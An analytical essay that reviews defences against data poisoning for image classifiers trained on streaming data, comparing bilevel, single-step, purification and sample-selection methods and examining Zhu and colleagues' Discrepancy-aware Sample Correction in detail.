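On one of the small synthetic problems used to time the methods, 10,000 outer updates with ten inner steps each took 115 seconds with reverse unrolling, 64 with implicit differentiation and 53 with Penalty. With one inner step each, all three took between 17 and 19 seconds, so the choice of method affects running time much less when the inner loop is short.

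Their largest tests concern false labels. The outer variable $u$ gives each training image a weight, so that mislabelled images count for less. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels corrupted, Penalty reached 79.0% accuracy, against 68.1% for implicit differentiation and 72.2% for training on all the data. A classifier trained only on the correctly labelled images reached 80.7%. However, Penalty relied on 10,000 trusted images, and training on those alone gave 70.3%. Weighting leaves the pixels unchanged, so it is closer to filtering than to correction.

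The method still requires a lot of computation for a large model. With a 28-layer Wide ResNet, Mehra and Hamm had enough compute for only one inner step per outer update. They reached 87.4% on CIFAR-10 with 36% false labels, while two methods designed for that problem reached 86.9% and 89.3%.

They also used Penalty to create poison. With 6% poisoned points, it cut the accuracy of a logistic classifier on handwritten digits to 67.6%, almost the same as the 66.9% from implicit differentiation. All these experiments use fixed datasets. On a stream, the repeated passes over old data would be a problem, and a batch's corrections are useless once the model has trained on that batch.

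### Single-loop and online methods

A single-loop method takes one step on each variable without waiting for the inner problem to converge. The simplest version alternates between lowering $f$ with respect to $u$ and lowering $g$ with respect to $v$. It was the fastest method in Mehra and Hamm's timings, at under 8 seconds for the problem above with one inner step, but it did not converge to the right solution. It ignores how changing $u$ alters the trained parameters. In sample correction, the validation loss depends on the pixel changes only through the model, so its direct gradient $\nabla_u f$ is zero and the method would never update the corrections.

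A useful single-loop method therefore has to keep an estimate of the missing term and improve it a little in each round. Penalty can run this way, and on one ten-dimensional problem it converged with a single inner step, while implicit differentiation needed at least ten.

Single-loop methods save work by starting each round from the previous round's answer. This works for the model's parameters, which carry over from batch to batch, but not for the pixel changes, because each batch contains new images and the search has to begin again. A single-loop method therefore can't shorten the inner loop that makes correction slow.

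Online bilevel optimisation allows both losses to change over time. Its guarantees usually take the form of a bound on regret, the total shortfall against the best choice in each round:

$$R_N=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[f_t(u_t,v_t^*(u_t))-\min_u f_t(u,v_t^*(u))\right].$$

If $R_N$ grows more slowly than the number of rounds $N$, the average shortfall goes to zero. Such proofs typically assume that the inner loss curves upwards in every direction, so that it has one minimum, and that the losses change slowly between rounds. When the outer loss has many local minima, they usually guarantee only that its gradients are small on average.

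Both assumptions are doubtful for a poisoned stream, because neural networks have many minima and the attacker has some control over the drift. Like Bose and colleagues' limits, regret bounds cover only the long-run average. If one trigger batch adds 3 to the loss in one round out of 10,000, the average rises by only 0.0003. These guarantees apply to changing objectives in general and are little help in predicting whether a classifier would withstand an attack.

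### Taking fewer steps

The simplest way to reduce computation is to correct each image in one step of size $\epsilon$, which takes two pairs of passes per update instead of eleven. One step works as well as several in the two-pixel classifier, but in a deep network one large step can miss a better image that several small steps would find.

Single-step methods have a longer history in min-max training. "Fast" adversarial training starts from a random point within the budget and takes one step to raise the loss. "Free" adversarial training gets gradients for both the pixels and the parameters from a single backward pass and updates both at once. It replays each batch several times, improving the perturbation each time, but runs fewer epochs, so the total computation stays close to that of ordinary training.

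The free method is a poor fit for a stream. A stream has no later epochs to cut, so five replays require five pairs of forward and backward passes. The learner also updates the model on the first replay, before it has computed any perturbation for the new images, so a poisoned batch causes one harmful update before the defence takes effect.

Single-step training can also fail suddenly, a problem researchers call catastrophic overfitting. The network still resists single-step attacks, but its accuracy under PGD collapses, often to almost zero within a short stretch of training. Its loss surface has become so curved that the gradient at the starting point no longer points towards the worst perturbation. The usual warning sign is a growing gap between single-step and multi-step accuracy, which a defender can check for by running full PGD on an occasional batch.

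The collapse undermines Tao and colleagues' guarantee against poisoning, because if a single step misses the highest loss within the budget, the loss it finds is too low to serve as an upper bound. It is less clear whether loss-lowering correction can fail in the same way, because training on an image whose loss is already low does little to push the network towards distorted gradients. Fast and free training were developed to reduce the computation needed to make classifiers robust on fixed, clean datasets, so their success there doesn't establish how they would behave on poisoned streams.

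### Stopping the search early

Some images need fewer steps than others. Friendly adversarial training, the milder variant in Tao and colleagues' tests, stops the search for each image once the model gets it wrong. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, choose the training image by solving

$$\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(x',y;\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathcal{L}(x',y;\theta)-\min_{y'}\mathcal{L}(x',y';\theta)\ge\rho.$$

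Under the constraint, the model's output must favour a wrong label by a margin of at least $\rho$. The learner trains on the lowest-loss image that meets this constraint. Although the formula contains a minimum, the method produces adversarial examples, not corrected samples.

In practice the learner runs ordinary PGD for at most $K$ steps. When the model first misclassifies the image, the learner takes $\tau$ further steps and stops. With $\tau=0$ it stops at the first misclassification, and with $\tau=K$ the method becomes ordinary PGD. The check needs no extra computation because the forward pass already gives the predicted class.

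Zhang and colleagues mainly want to protect accuracy. Full PGD can push an image so far across the decision boundary that it lands among images of another class, and a network has trouble fitting both. Using a small network and two CIFAR-10 classes, they show that 20 full steps made the classes overlap heavily in the network's seventh layer, while early stopping kept them mostly apart. They also derive a tighter upper bound on the adversarial risk than the one behind TRADES.

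Stopping early saves less computation as the model improves, because a robust model takes more steps to fool. The saving also depends on the software. If 60 images in a batch of 100 stop after two steps and the other 40 need all ten, the batch takes 520 image-steps instead of 1,000, but the learner still has to wait for ten steps in sequence. On a processor with capacity to spare, this may save very little time.

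A similar rule could shorten correction by stopping as soon as the model gives the image its supplied label. In the two-pixel example, the model already classifies the clean image $(0.3,0.4)$ correctly, so it would need no steps. The loss-raising poison $(0.2,0.5)$ would need two steps of 0.025 per pixel and stop at $(0.25,0.45)$, halfway back to the original. The rule saves computation and leaves most clean images unchanged, but it would also leave unchanged any poison that the model already classifies correctly. Zhu and colleagues' DSC also stops early, but it uses Memorization Discrepancy rather than the predicted class to decide when.

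Tao and colleagues' tests of this method on poisoned data used fixed datasets, so they say nothing about keeping up with a stream.

### A nested search with a measured cost

Qin and colleagues' transfer attack is a useful comparison because several groups have tried to reduce the computation needed for the same kind of nested search. Each of its $K=400$ outer rounds can include an inner search of $T$ steps, and their usual inner budget of 16/255 and step size of 2/255 imply $T=8$. Without shortcuts, each image would need $400+400\times8=3{,}600$ pairs of forward and backward passes, nine times as many as the attack without the inner search.

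With the "late start" that leaves out the first 100 inner searches, the cost becomes

$$K+(K-K_{\text{LS}})\,T=400+300\times8=2{,}800,$$

where $K_{\text{LS}}$ is the round in which the inner search begins. This saves 22% of the work, but the attack still costs seven times as much as the plain one.

Starting late usually improves the attack as well. Across the basic targeted attacks, it raised the average success rate by 2.6 points. The benefit grew as Qin and colleagues delayed the start further, and levelled off after about 100 rounds. The exceptions were mostly attacks built on the Inception-v3 network, where a late start sometimes lowered success by a point or so.

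I wouldn't copy the late start in a stream defence. The attacker loses nothing by doing a rough job in the first 100 rounds, because only the final image matters, but a learner on a stream starts each update from the previous model. If the defender leaves the early batches uncorrected, an accumulative attacker can use them to prepare the model.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, replace the inner search with a penalty on the gradient. A small gradient around the adversarial image means that the loss changes little nearby, which is what the inner search was meant to achieve. Differentiating a gradient's length requires second derivatives, but these can be approximated from two ordinary gradients:

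$$\nabla_x^2\mathcal{L}(x)\,d\ \approx\ \frac{\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x+\alpha d)-\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x)}{\alpha},$$

where $d$ is the direction of interest and $\alpha$ a small distance. The attack averages this calculation over 20 random points near the image and runs for ten rounds.

For 1,000 images on one graphics card, the plain ten-round attack took 52 seconds. With exact second derivatives, it took 470 seconds and nearly five times the memory. With the approximation, it took 96 seconds and no additional memory. These timings are for a simplified version of the attack without the 20 random points. The approximation kept most of the improvement in success rate. Against one hidden network, the plain attack succeeded 27.8% of the time, compared with 39.2% with exact derivatives and 37.9% with the approximation.

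The attack that Qiu and colleagues propose needs even less computation. It looks for a region where the average loss is high and varies little. To do this, it needs the worst points in the region, and it estimates their direction from the gradients of the previous two rounds instead of searching for them. Qiu and colleagues report better results than the best earlier method with half the computation.

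The table counts gradient calculations for one image. The third column assumes that a processor can handle all the random points in a round at once.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Gradients in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain attack, 400 rounds | 400 | 400 |
| Qin and colleagues, no late start | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Qin and colleagues, late start | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Ge and colleagues | 400 | 20 |
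| Qiu and colleagues | 200 | 10 |

The third column, which gives the longest chain of dependent steps, matters more when a deadline is tight. Ge and colleagues' method uses a seventh as many gradients as the late-start attack, and its longest chain is 140 times shorter.

Attacks that replace the inner search with less computation do not appear to be weaker than the search itself. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, images built on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 91.2% of the time with their own method, 90.6% with Ge and colleagues' and 74.2% with Qin and colleagues'. The last figure is doubtful because Ge and colleagues measured 84.5% for the same attack between the same two networks, but even that is lower than the other two rates.

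The finite-difference approximation could also make the exact reversal cheaper. Moving the parameters a small distance $h$ along the validation gradient gives

$$\nabla_x\!\left[g_{\text{val}}^{\top}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)\right]\approx\frac{\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta+h\,g_{\text{val}})-\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)}{h}.$$

In the two-pixel example, suppose the poison is $(0.4,0.3)$ and the validation gradient is $(0,-0.2)$, the case in which loss-lowering correction did harm. With $h=0.1$, the formula gives $(-0.028,0.090)$. PGD uses only the signs, so it would darken the first pixel and brighten the second, which leads back to the clean image $(0.3,0.4)$. Ten steps would take 20 pairs of passes, plus one for the validation gradient and one for the update. This is twice the computation of the loss-lowering surrogate and still requires trusted data, but it avoids second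 derivatives.

Qiu and colleagues' reuse of old gradients is harder to adapt because it relies on returning to the same image repeatedly. All three groups attacked models that were already trained and did not train on the images they produced, so their results show how to reduce the computation in a nested search but not whether the result would protect a model during training.

### Doing the work in advance

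A defender can also take the search out of the training loop. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, compute one perturbation for each training image and use it for the rest of training. After as few as five epochs, they solve

$$\epsilon_i=\arg\min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\zeta}\ D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(f(x_i+\epsilon)\,\Vert\,f(x_i)\right)-\lambda\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2.$$

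The first term measures how much the noise changes the model's predicted probabilities, and the second rewards large noise. The result is the largest noise, within a limit $\zeta$ per pixel, that leaves the prediction almost the same. The noise collects in parts of the image where it barely affects the prediction. At each later update, the learner adds this stored noise and a little fresh random noise.

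The method is designed to counter targeted and backdoor poisoning. Liu and colleagues find that effective gradient-matching poison lies in a small region of unusually high loss, and that a slight further change disrupts the gradient match. The stored noise flattens many of these regions, and the random noise alters the parts of the image that the stored noise does not change.

Unlike correction, friendly noise doesn't use the label, so a false label cannot pull the image towards the wrong class. It also doesn't try to lower the loss, so a model with distorted weights is less likely to reinforce its own errors. But it doesn't undo the poisoning. If an availability attack has left a strong pattern in every image of a class, noise that preserves the model's predictions may preserve that pattern too.

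The noise has to be generated after the model has learned roughly where the class boundaries lie, or it won't be useful, but before the attack has succeeded. Liu and colleagues report that noise generated with one network also protects others, so a small network could prepare it for a larger one. They tested the defence against several targeted and hidden-trigger attacks, including gradient matching, and report only a slight loss of accuracy. These tests also used fixed datasets.

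The search adds little computation per use only if training uses each image many times. A 20-step search spread over 40 epochs adds half a pair of passes per use. If training sees each image only once, as in a stream, the same search adds 20 pairs per use, more than a ten-step correction. Only random noise still adds almost no computation, and Tao and colleagues found that random noise alone did little against availability attacks.

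Purification cleans the data before the classifier is trained on it, using a generative model that has learned what ordinary images look like. PureGen (2024) does this with energy-based models, which assign low energy to realistic images, and with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. An energy-based model moves the image towards lower energy in many small, partly random steps. A diffusion model adds some noise to the image and then removes it in stages. Both methods are meant to remove the poison while preserving the image's content.

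Purification requires training a generative model first and then passing each image through it many times. For streaming data, it still has a practical advantage over correction. It doesn't depend on the classifier's current parameters, so separate machines can clean many batches at once while the classifier trains on earlier ones. Each image reaches the classifier later, but with enough machines the classifier can train at its normal speed.

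PureGen was tested against targeted and backdoor poison in fixed datasets, and those tests don't show how well purification would work against accumulative poisoning. The generative model would also go out of date as the data stream changed. If users began to upload a new kind of photograph, purification might remove genuine new features along with the poison, and the operator would have to retrain the generative model on recent data that might itself be poisoned.

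## Deciding which samples to correct

A defender can avoid most of the inner loop's computation by correcting only suspicious samples. If a forward pass counts as one unit, ten correction steps take 20 units per image, and checking an image by running it once through each of two models takes 2. If the check flags one image in 20, checking and correction together take an average of 3 units per image. As with early stopping, the saving in elapsed time is smaller.

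Selecting which samples to correct also protects accuracy on clean data. Zhu and colleagues lost seven points on CIFAR-10 by correcting every clean sample, and the same baseline lost accuracy on two other datasets. Over 100 clean batches, it scored 49.5% on CIFAR-100, against 55.8% for ordinary training, and 89.9% on SVHN, against 93.4%. The doubt about the baseline's direction applies to these results too.

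A selector has to be very accurate when poison is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 images are poisoned, and a selector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the clean ones. It flags 90 poisoned images and 990 clean ones, so about 92% of the corrections are made to clean images.

### Memorization Discrepancy

Zhu and colleagues select samples by comparing two versions of the defender's own model. Let $p$ be the class probabilities that a checkpoint from $k$ epochs ago gives for an image, and $q$ the probabilities that the current model gives for the same image. Memorization Discrepancy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

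$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c},$$

where $c$ runs over the classes. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows when the current model gives little probability to a class that the earlier one thought likely. The defender needs neither the clean original nor a validation set, only a stored checkpoint.

The attacker fits the poison to the current model's gradients. An earlier model has different gradients, so the same small change should affect it less, and the two models should disagree more about a poisoned image than about a clean one. Zhu and colleagues found both effects in their CIFAR-10 simulation. Comparing the model with a version one epoch older barely separated poisoned from clean data, but comparing it with even older versions separated them much better.

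An example with two classes shows a gap in this reasoning. Suppose the earlier model gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 and, for simplicity, the poison does not affect that model.

| Image | Current model's probability for the correct class | Memorization Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.154 |
| Poison that strongly raises the loss | 0.30 | 0.339 |
| Poison that slightly raises the loss | 0.70 | 0 |
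| Poison that lowers the loss | 0.99 | 0.778 |

The slightly harmful poison cancels what the model has learned since the checkpoint, so the two models' outputs match and the image looks safer than a clean one. The loss-lowering poison has the highest score, although correcting it would move it further from the original. A high score therefore shows only that the models' outputs differ, not which way the defender should change the image. Zhu and colleagues' formal assumption also says only that the poison changes the two models' outputs by different amounts, without specifying which changes more.

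The order of the two models also matters, because KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping them changes the clean image's score from 0.154 to 0.116. Zhu and colleagues put the earlier model first in their definition and the current model first in their correction algorithm, so anyone who reuses a threshold should check which order produced it. Zhu and colleagues found a similar trend with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric.

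### The theorem behind the measure

Zhu and colleagues support the measure with a theorem about how the gap between poison and clean data depends on training. Let $\hat{x}_t$ be a poison sample made against the current model, $\hat{x}_{t-k}$ one made from the same clean image $x$ against the earlier model, and $S$ a clean dataset. Writing $D$ for a measure of difference between outputs, the theorem states that during some period of training

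$$D\big(f(\hat{x}_t;\theta_t),f(\hat{x}_{t-k};\theta_{t-k})\big)-D\big(f(x;\theta_t),f(x;\theta_{t-k})\big)\ \propto\ \mathcal{L}(S;\theta_{t-k})-\mathcal{L}(S;\theta_t).$$

The left side is how much more the two models disagree on poisoned samples than on clean ones. The right side is how much the clean loss has fallen since the checkpoint. If the relation holds, an older checkpoint with a higher loss should make poisoned samples easier to spot.

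A training step on a clean sample lowers the clean loss, and a step on a poisoned sample raises it. Zhu and colleagues assume that the difference between the two gradients is proportional to the damage the attacker can still do, which is the gap between the model's current clean loss and the loss of a fully poisoned model. They write this relation for both models, replace gradients with losses and losses with outputs, and subtract.

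These steps aren't a proof. Subtracting two proportional relations gives a third only if both have the same constant, and nothing in the argument shows that the earlier and current models share one. The step from losses to outputs also fails in general, because cross-entropy depends only on the correct class's probability, while KL divergence depends on all of them. The last step turns a comparison of poison with clean data on one model into a comparison of two models on one sample. That would require differences to add like lengths along a line, but KL divergences don't add that way.

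Even a complete proof would concern a different quantity from the one the defender measures. The theorem concerns poison generated separately against each model, whereas the defender runs the same received image through both models.

The theorem is better read as a conjecture, which Zhu and colleagues' test partly supports. On CIFAR-10, the discrepancy and the fall in loss rose together as they went back from epoch 40 to about epoch 5. The relation became inconsistent in the earliest epochs, which they attribute to unstable optimisation. But in another experiment, poisoned samples still scored higher on average than clean ones with a checkpoint from epoch 1. The measure can apparently work where the theorem's relation doesn't hold, so something other than the fall in loss may explain why it works.

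### Measurements on three networks

Zhu and colleagues also measured the discrepancy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, the older VGG-11 and a small convolutional network called SmallCNN. The table shows how the scores change with the age of the checkpoint.

| Epochs back | ResNet clean | ResNet poison | VGG-11 clean | VGG-11 poison | SmallCNN clean | SmallCNN poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.434 | 0.733 | 0.524 | 0.331 | 0.427 | 1.044 |
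| 8 | 0.409 | 0.682 | 0.415 | 0.449 | 0.677 | 1.495 |
| 12 | 0.463 | 1.093 | 0.517 | 0.420 | 0.482 | 1.085 |
| 16 | 0.398 | 1.040 | 0.829 | 0.801 | 0.532 | 0.948 |
| 20 | 0.472 | 1.583 | 0.945 | 0.893 | 0.463 | 1.913 |
| 24 | 0.527 | 1.435 | 1.321 | 1.254 | 0.643 | 1.884 |
| 28 | 0.726 | 4.019 | 1.977 | 3.652 | 1.054 | 3.739 |
| 32 | 1.319 | 2.642 | 2.830 | 6.739 | 0.652 | 3.341 |
| 36 | 2.459 | 4.096 | 5.699 | 14.536 | 1.894 | 5.796 |

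On ResNet and SmallCNN, poisoned data scores higher than clean data at every interval. On VGG-11, clean data scores higher at 4, 12, 16, 20 and 24 epochs. Poisoned data scores only 8% higher at 8 epochs, and clearly higher only from 28 epochs. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon generally occurs across networks, which is fair for long intervals but overstated for VGG-11 at short ones. A defender who used VGG-11 with a 20-epoch interval, roughly the age of the checkpoint in their main ResNet-18 experiments, would tend to correct the wrong images.

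Going further back doesn't always help either. On ResNet, poisoned samples score 5.5 times as high as clean ones with a checkpoint from 28 epochs earlier, but only 1.7 times as high with one from 36 epochs earlier, about the same ratio as with 4. Clean scores also rise, because an old checkpoint's predictions differ from the current model's on many ordinary images.

The table gives one figure for each case and doesn't show how much individual images vary. A defender needs to know that spread, because many individual scores can overlap even when poison has twice the average score of clean data. The gap also narrows as the attacker's perturbation budget shrinks, and some of the clearest illustrations use budgets of 0.064 and 0.1, or about 16 and 25 pixel levels, instead of the usual 8.

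### Unusual images that nobody has poisoned

Natural images can also produce large disagreements. Zhu and colleagues tested this by giving a CIFAR-10 model photographs of house numbers from SVHN, which belong to none of its ten classes. As they moved to older checkpoints, the scores of poisoned CIFAR-10 images changed more than those of the house numbers. They add that house numbers look so different from the expected images that a service could remove them by other means.

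The comparison is encouraging, but a defender with a single checkpoint gets only one score per image and can't see how it changes with the interval. To select samples by that change, the defender would have to store several checkpoints and run each image through all of them.

House numbers are also an easy case. A harder case would be a new breed of dog, or a familiar object photographed with a new camera, where the label is valid and the service wants to learn from the image. A clean image that the model has only recently learned to classify will probably score highly too, because the earlier model still gets it wrong. Such images may partly explain why clean CIFAR-10 data still met the finished defence's condition for correction 28% of the time.

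### Counting the steps to another class

Backdoor research offers a signal that needs no old checkpoint. Yin, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2025), run PGD on every training image and count the steps until the model's prediction changes. Images with a backdoor trigger take more steps than clean images because the perturbation has to overcome the strong link the model has learned between the trigger and the attacker's class.

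Once that happens, the model tends to classify the image by its actual content. Across six kinds of backdoor, the new class was the image's true label at least 40% of the time, compared with about 11% for a random choice among the nine other CIFAR-10 classes.

The defence uses both observations:

1. Train a model on the whole poisoned dataset.
2. Run PGD on each image, recording the number of steps and the class that the image changes to.
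3. Increase the step counts of images with small gradients relative to the others, since backdoored images usually have small gradients, and rank the images.
4. Treat the top 20% as poisoned, give them their new classes as labels and retrain briefly.
5. Lower the percentage by two points at a time until accuracy comes close to that of the original model.

With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the method cut the average success rate of the six attacks from 99.73% to 0.33%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 86.8% to 85.0%. On German traffic signs, attack success fell from 99.62% to 0.08%. In a comparison on five of the six attacks, the method identified 98.35% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.35% of the clean ones. A method that selects images by their loss identified 90.90% and wrongly flagged 1.08%.

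Yin and colleagues also compared three ways to treat the flagged images. Training the model to unlearn them left an attack success rate of 2.77% and clean accuracy of 78.52%. Relabeling them at random gave 1.26% and 83.24%, and using the labels found by PGD gave 0.33% and 84.99%. Most of the protection therefore comes from breaking the link between the images and the attacker's class, and the PGD labels mainly recover accuracy.

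The signal does not transfer directly to the attacks that sample correction targets. Accumulative poison keeps its correct label, so relabelling would introduce an error. Poison can also take fewer steps to change class than a clean image. In the two-pixel classifier used earlier, with steps of 0.025 per pixel and no limit on the total change, the clean image changes class after three steps. The loss-lowering poison takes seven, but the loss-raising poison takes none because the model already misclassifies it. Sample correction would lower the loss of images with low step counts and leave those with high counts unchanged. The step count would supply the direction that Memorization Discrepancy lacks, although clean but difficult images also change class in few steps.

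Computation is another obstacle, because counting steps requires the same kind of inner loop that selection is supposed to avoid, and the ranking needs the whole dataset and a model already trained on it. The method is also less reliable when only 1% of the images carry a trigger, because a small number of poisoned images has a weaker effect on the model.

### Dropping samples instead of correcting them

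A defender can also discard a flagged sample. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, do this for targeted attacks, and first examine which poisoned images cause the damage. Of 500 images made by gradient matching, only about 8% were responsible for the attack's success when the model was trained from scratch. When only the last layer was trained on top of a fixed network, about 90% were responsible, because the attacker then has a much simpler gradient to imitate.

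At different points in training, the effective poisoned images lay inside the poisoned class, inside the target's class or between the two. They did not have the highest loss or the lowest confidence, so dropping images by either measure removed many clean ones and missed much of the effective poison. Gradients distinguished the effective images better, because each one's gradient moves from its own starting point towards the target's gradient and ends up unlike those of both its own class and the other poisoned images.

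Yang and colleagues' method, Effective Poison Identification (EPIC), looks for this isolation. After some warm-up epochs, it chooses representative images in each class, called medoids, whose gradients are close to those of the rest. It assigns every image to its nearest medoid and drops any medoid with no other image assigned to it. It repeats the search every few epochs. To save computation, it compares only the gradients at the input to the network's last layer.

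The next table gives results for gradient matching on CIFAR-10 over 40 epochs, with 1% of the images poisoned. The percentages beside EPIC show the share of images chosen as medoids.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.48% | 15 min |
| EPIC, 10% | 2.7% | 90.92% | 22 min |
| EPIC, 30% | 1.0% | 87.03% | 17 min |
| Geiping and colleagues' simulated attacks, middle setting | 1% | 90.67% | 2 h 2 min |
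| Clipped gradients with added noise | 2% | 70.34% | 16 min |

Dropping samples gives nearly the same protection as training against simulated attacks in less than a fifth of the time. EPIC finishes sooner with 30% medoids than with 10% because it discards more data, but its accuracy is about four points lower. EPIC was less effective against a hidden-trigger backdoor, whose success rate fell from 78.54% to 11.55% over 200 epochs.

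When the detector mistakes a clean image for a poisoned one, dropping the image has an advantage over correcting it. The model loses a training example but doesn't train on an altered version of it. Dropping also doesn't require the defender to set a perturbation budget or know whether the attacker raised or lowered the loss.

If the attacker poisons whole batches, as Pang and colleagues did in their main tests, dropping every suspicious sample would stop the model from learning, which may be what the attacker wants. Correcting the samples would let the model keep learning, provided the corrected images are still useful. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a version that drops flagged samples, so their results don't show whether correcting the selected images works better than discarding them.

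EPIC would be hard to run on a stream. A batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains only about ten from each class, too few to tell an isolated gradient from an ordinary one. The gradients of accumulative poison are probably also less isolated, since the attacker steers the entire batch in a common direction.

### Signals designed for streams

Recent detectors for streams mostly test whole batches or tasks instead of individual images. *Renewable Online Expectile Regression for Heterogeneous Streaming Data with Abnormal Batches* (2026) uses expectile regression, which can weight over- and under-predictions differently. The algorithm computes a Lagrange multiplier statistic for each batch and drops the batch if the statistic exceeds a chi-squared threshold. Otherwise it updates the model and keeps only a few summary statistics, so the memory needed doesn't grow with the stream.

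Such tests generally measure how strongly a batch's gradient pulls the model away from its current estimate. They would expose a crude attack, but an accumulative attacker keeps each batch's gradient close to normal. They also reject some ordinary batches, about one in 20 at the usual 5% significance level.

Hu and Duan use two consecutive tasks because one large update could mean either that the newest task is poisoned or that it is clean and correcting damage from earlier poison. Their score cancels the influence of everything before those two tasks, and the defender raises an alarm when the score far exceeds its recent average. The defender can't tell from an alarm which of the two tasks was poisoned, so it discards both updates. With ten separate attacks in 100 tasks, it could discard ten clean tasks along with the poisoned ones.

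The score also detected every attack on a convolutional network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Computing the full score requires storing $3p^2+2p$ numbers for a model with $p$ parameters, or about $3.6\times10^{14}$ for a ResNet-18. A large network would need the suggested approximation, which keeps only the diagonal of each matrix of second derivatives. If the noise can have any distribution, the theoretical threshold rises with the square root of the number of tasks, so a stream 100 times as long needs a threshold ten times as high.

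Pawlak and colleagues use one early task, which they assume is clean, to set the threshold for restoring a saved model. They add up the changes in activations, express the growth of that sum as an angle, and roll the model back if a later task has a steeper angle. In their tests, 8% of the tasks were poisoned. The published detection rates imply that the detector also flagged about 7% of clean tasks in the test with simple corruptions and 12% in the bait test. About half of the rollbacks in the first test and two-thirds in the second would therefore have discarded clean tasks.

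Unlike correction, rollback can undo damage after an update, but it also lets an attacker cause harm by provoking false alarms. *Online AutoML* (2026) describes this risk for drift detectors, which monitor a stream for genuine changes and often reset the model when they find one. Poison that alters the pattern of errors can trigger these detectors and cause needless resets. The same could happen with any strong response to an alarm, whereas a false alarm in sample correction changes one image by at most the perturbation budget.

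## Discrepancy-aware Sample Correction: procedure and results

Zhu and colleagues presented Discrepancy-aware Sample Correction (DSC), a defence that alters training images to lower their loss, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. DSC changes an image only while its Memorization Discrepancy, the difference between the current model's output and an older checkpoint's output for that image, exceeds a threshold $P$. Their experiments are the most direct test so far of sample correction on a poisoned stream.

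### The correction loop

The defender stores one old checkpoint $\theta^*$ and chooses a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, a step size $\delta$ and a step limit $K$. For each incoming batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. Copy each received image $x$ to $\tilde{x}$ and set a counter $n$ to 1.
2. Run $\tilde{x}$ through the current model and the checkpoint, and compute the discrepancy between their outputs.
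3. If the discrepancy exceeds $P$ and $n$ is less than $K$, move $\tilde{x}$ one PGD step in the loss-lowering direction, add 1 to $n$ and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop changing the image.
5. Once every image in the batch has stopped, update the model once on the corrected images, using the labels they arrived with.

An image that starts at or below the threshold enters the update unchanged. Because the counter starts at 1, no image gets more than $K-1$ steps.

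Zhu and colleagues also write the correction as an optimisation problem:

$$\tilde{x}=\arg\min_{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{B}[x,\epsilon]}\ell(f(x),y)\quad\text{s.t.}\quad \mathbb{D}\big(f(\tilde{x};\theta),f(\tilde{x};\theta^*)\big)>P,$$

where $\mathcal{B}[x,\epsilon]$ is the set of images within the budget and $\mathbb{D}$ is the discrepancy. This formula doesn't match the algorithm. The loss contains the received image $x$ instead of $\tilde{x}$, so no choice of $\tilde{x}$ can lower it, which is probably a misprint. The constraint also requires the finished image to keep a discrepancy above $P$, whereas the algorithm stops as soon as the discrepancy falls to $P$ or below. The inequality makes sense as the condition for taking another step, and anyone implementing DSC should follow the algorithm.

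A step that lowers the loss is not guaranteed to lower the discrepancy, because the loss depends only on the current model, while the discrepancy also depends on the checkpoint. The table gives an invented example with two classes and $P = 0.52$. For each of two images, it lists the probability of the supplied label under the current model, the probability under the checkpoint, and the resulting discrepancy.

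| Steps taken | Loss-raising poison | Clean image the model learned recently |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20, 0.80: 0.832 | 0.95, 0.40: 0.698 |
| 1 | 0.35, 0.82: 0.537 | 0.97, 0.45: 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.84: 0.310 | 0.98, 0.50: 0.595 |
| 3 | stopped | 0.985, 0.55: 0.523 |
| 4 | stopped | 0.99, 0.60: 0.459 |

Correction of the poisoned image stops after two steps, when the current model still gives its label a probability of only one half. The clean image takes four steps, although the model classified it confidently from the start. If the checkpoint had stayed at 0.40, the clean image's discrepancy would have risen to 0.856 and the loop would have continued towards its limit. The early stop therefore limits correction to images on which the models' predictions differ, but the number of steps doesn't necessarily reflect how much correction an image needs.

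### Setting the threshold

The threshold rises with the batch number $m$:

$$P=\mu+\tau m.$$

Zhu and colleagues estimate $\mu$ and $\tau$ from clean burn-in data, setting them to 0.5 and 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and to 1.7 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, $P$ is therefore 0.52 for the first batch and 0.56 for the third. The checkpoint in their main CIFAR experiments comes from epoch 20 of the 40-epoch burn-in phase and stays fixed. As the current model moves away from it, the discrepancy on clean images tends to grow, so the threshold has to grow too.

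They also measured that growth on clean batches. The next table compares the average clean discrepancy with the threshold that the formula gives.

| Dataset | Clean average, batch 1 | Threshold, batch 1 | Clean average, batch 10 | Threshold, batch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.294 | 0.52 | 0.811 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.798 | 1.80 | over 3.3 | 2.70 |
| SVHN | 0.078 | 0.52 | 0.153 | 0.70 |

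The clean average exceeds the threshold within ten batches on both CIFAR datasets but stays far below it on SVHN. With the same constants, DSC is therefore much more selective on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, provided these measurements use the same checkpoints as the main experiments.

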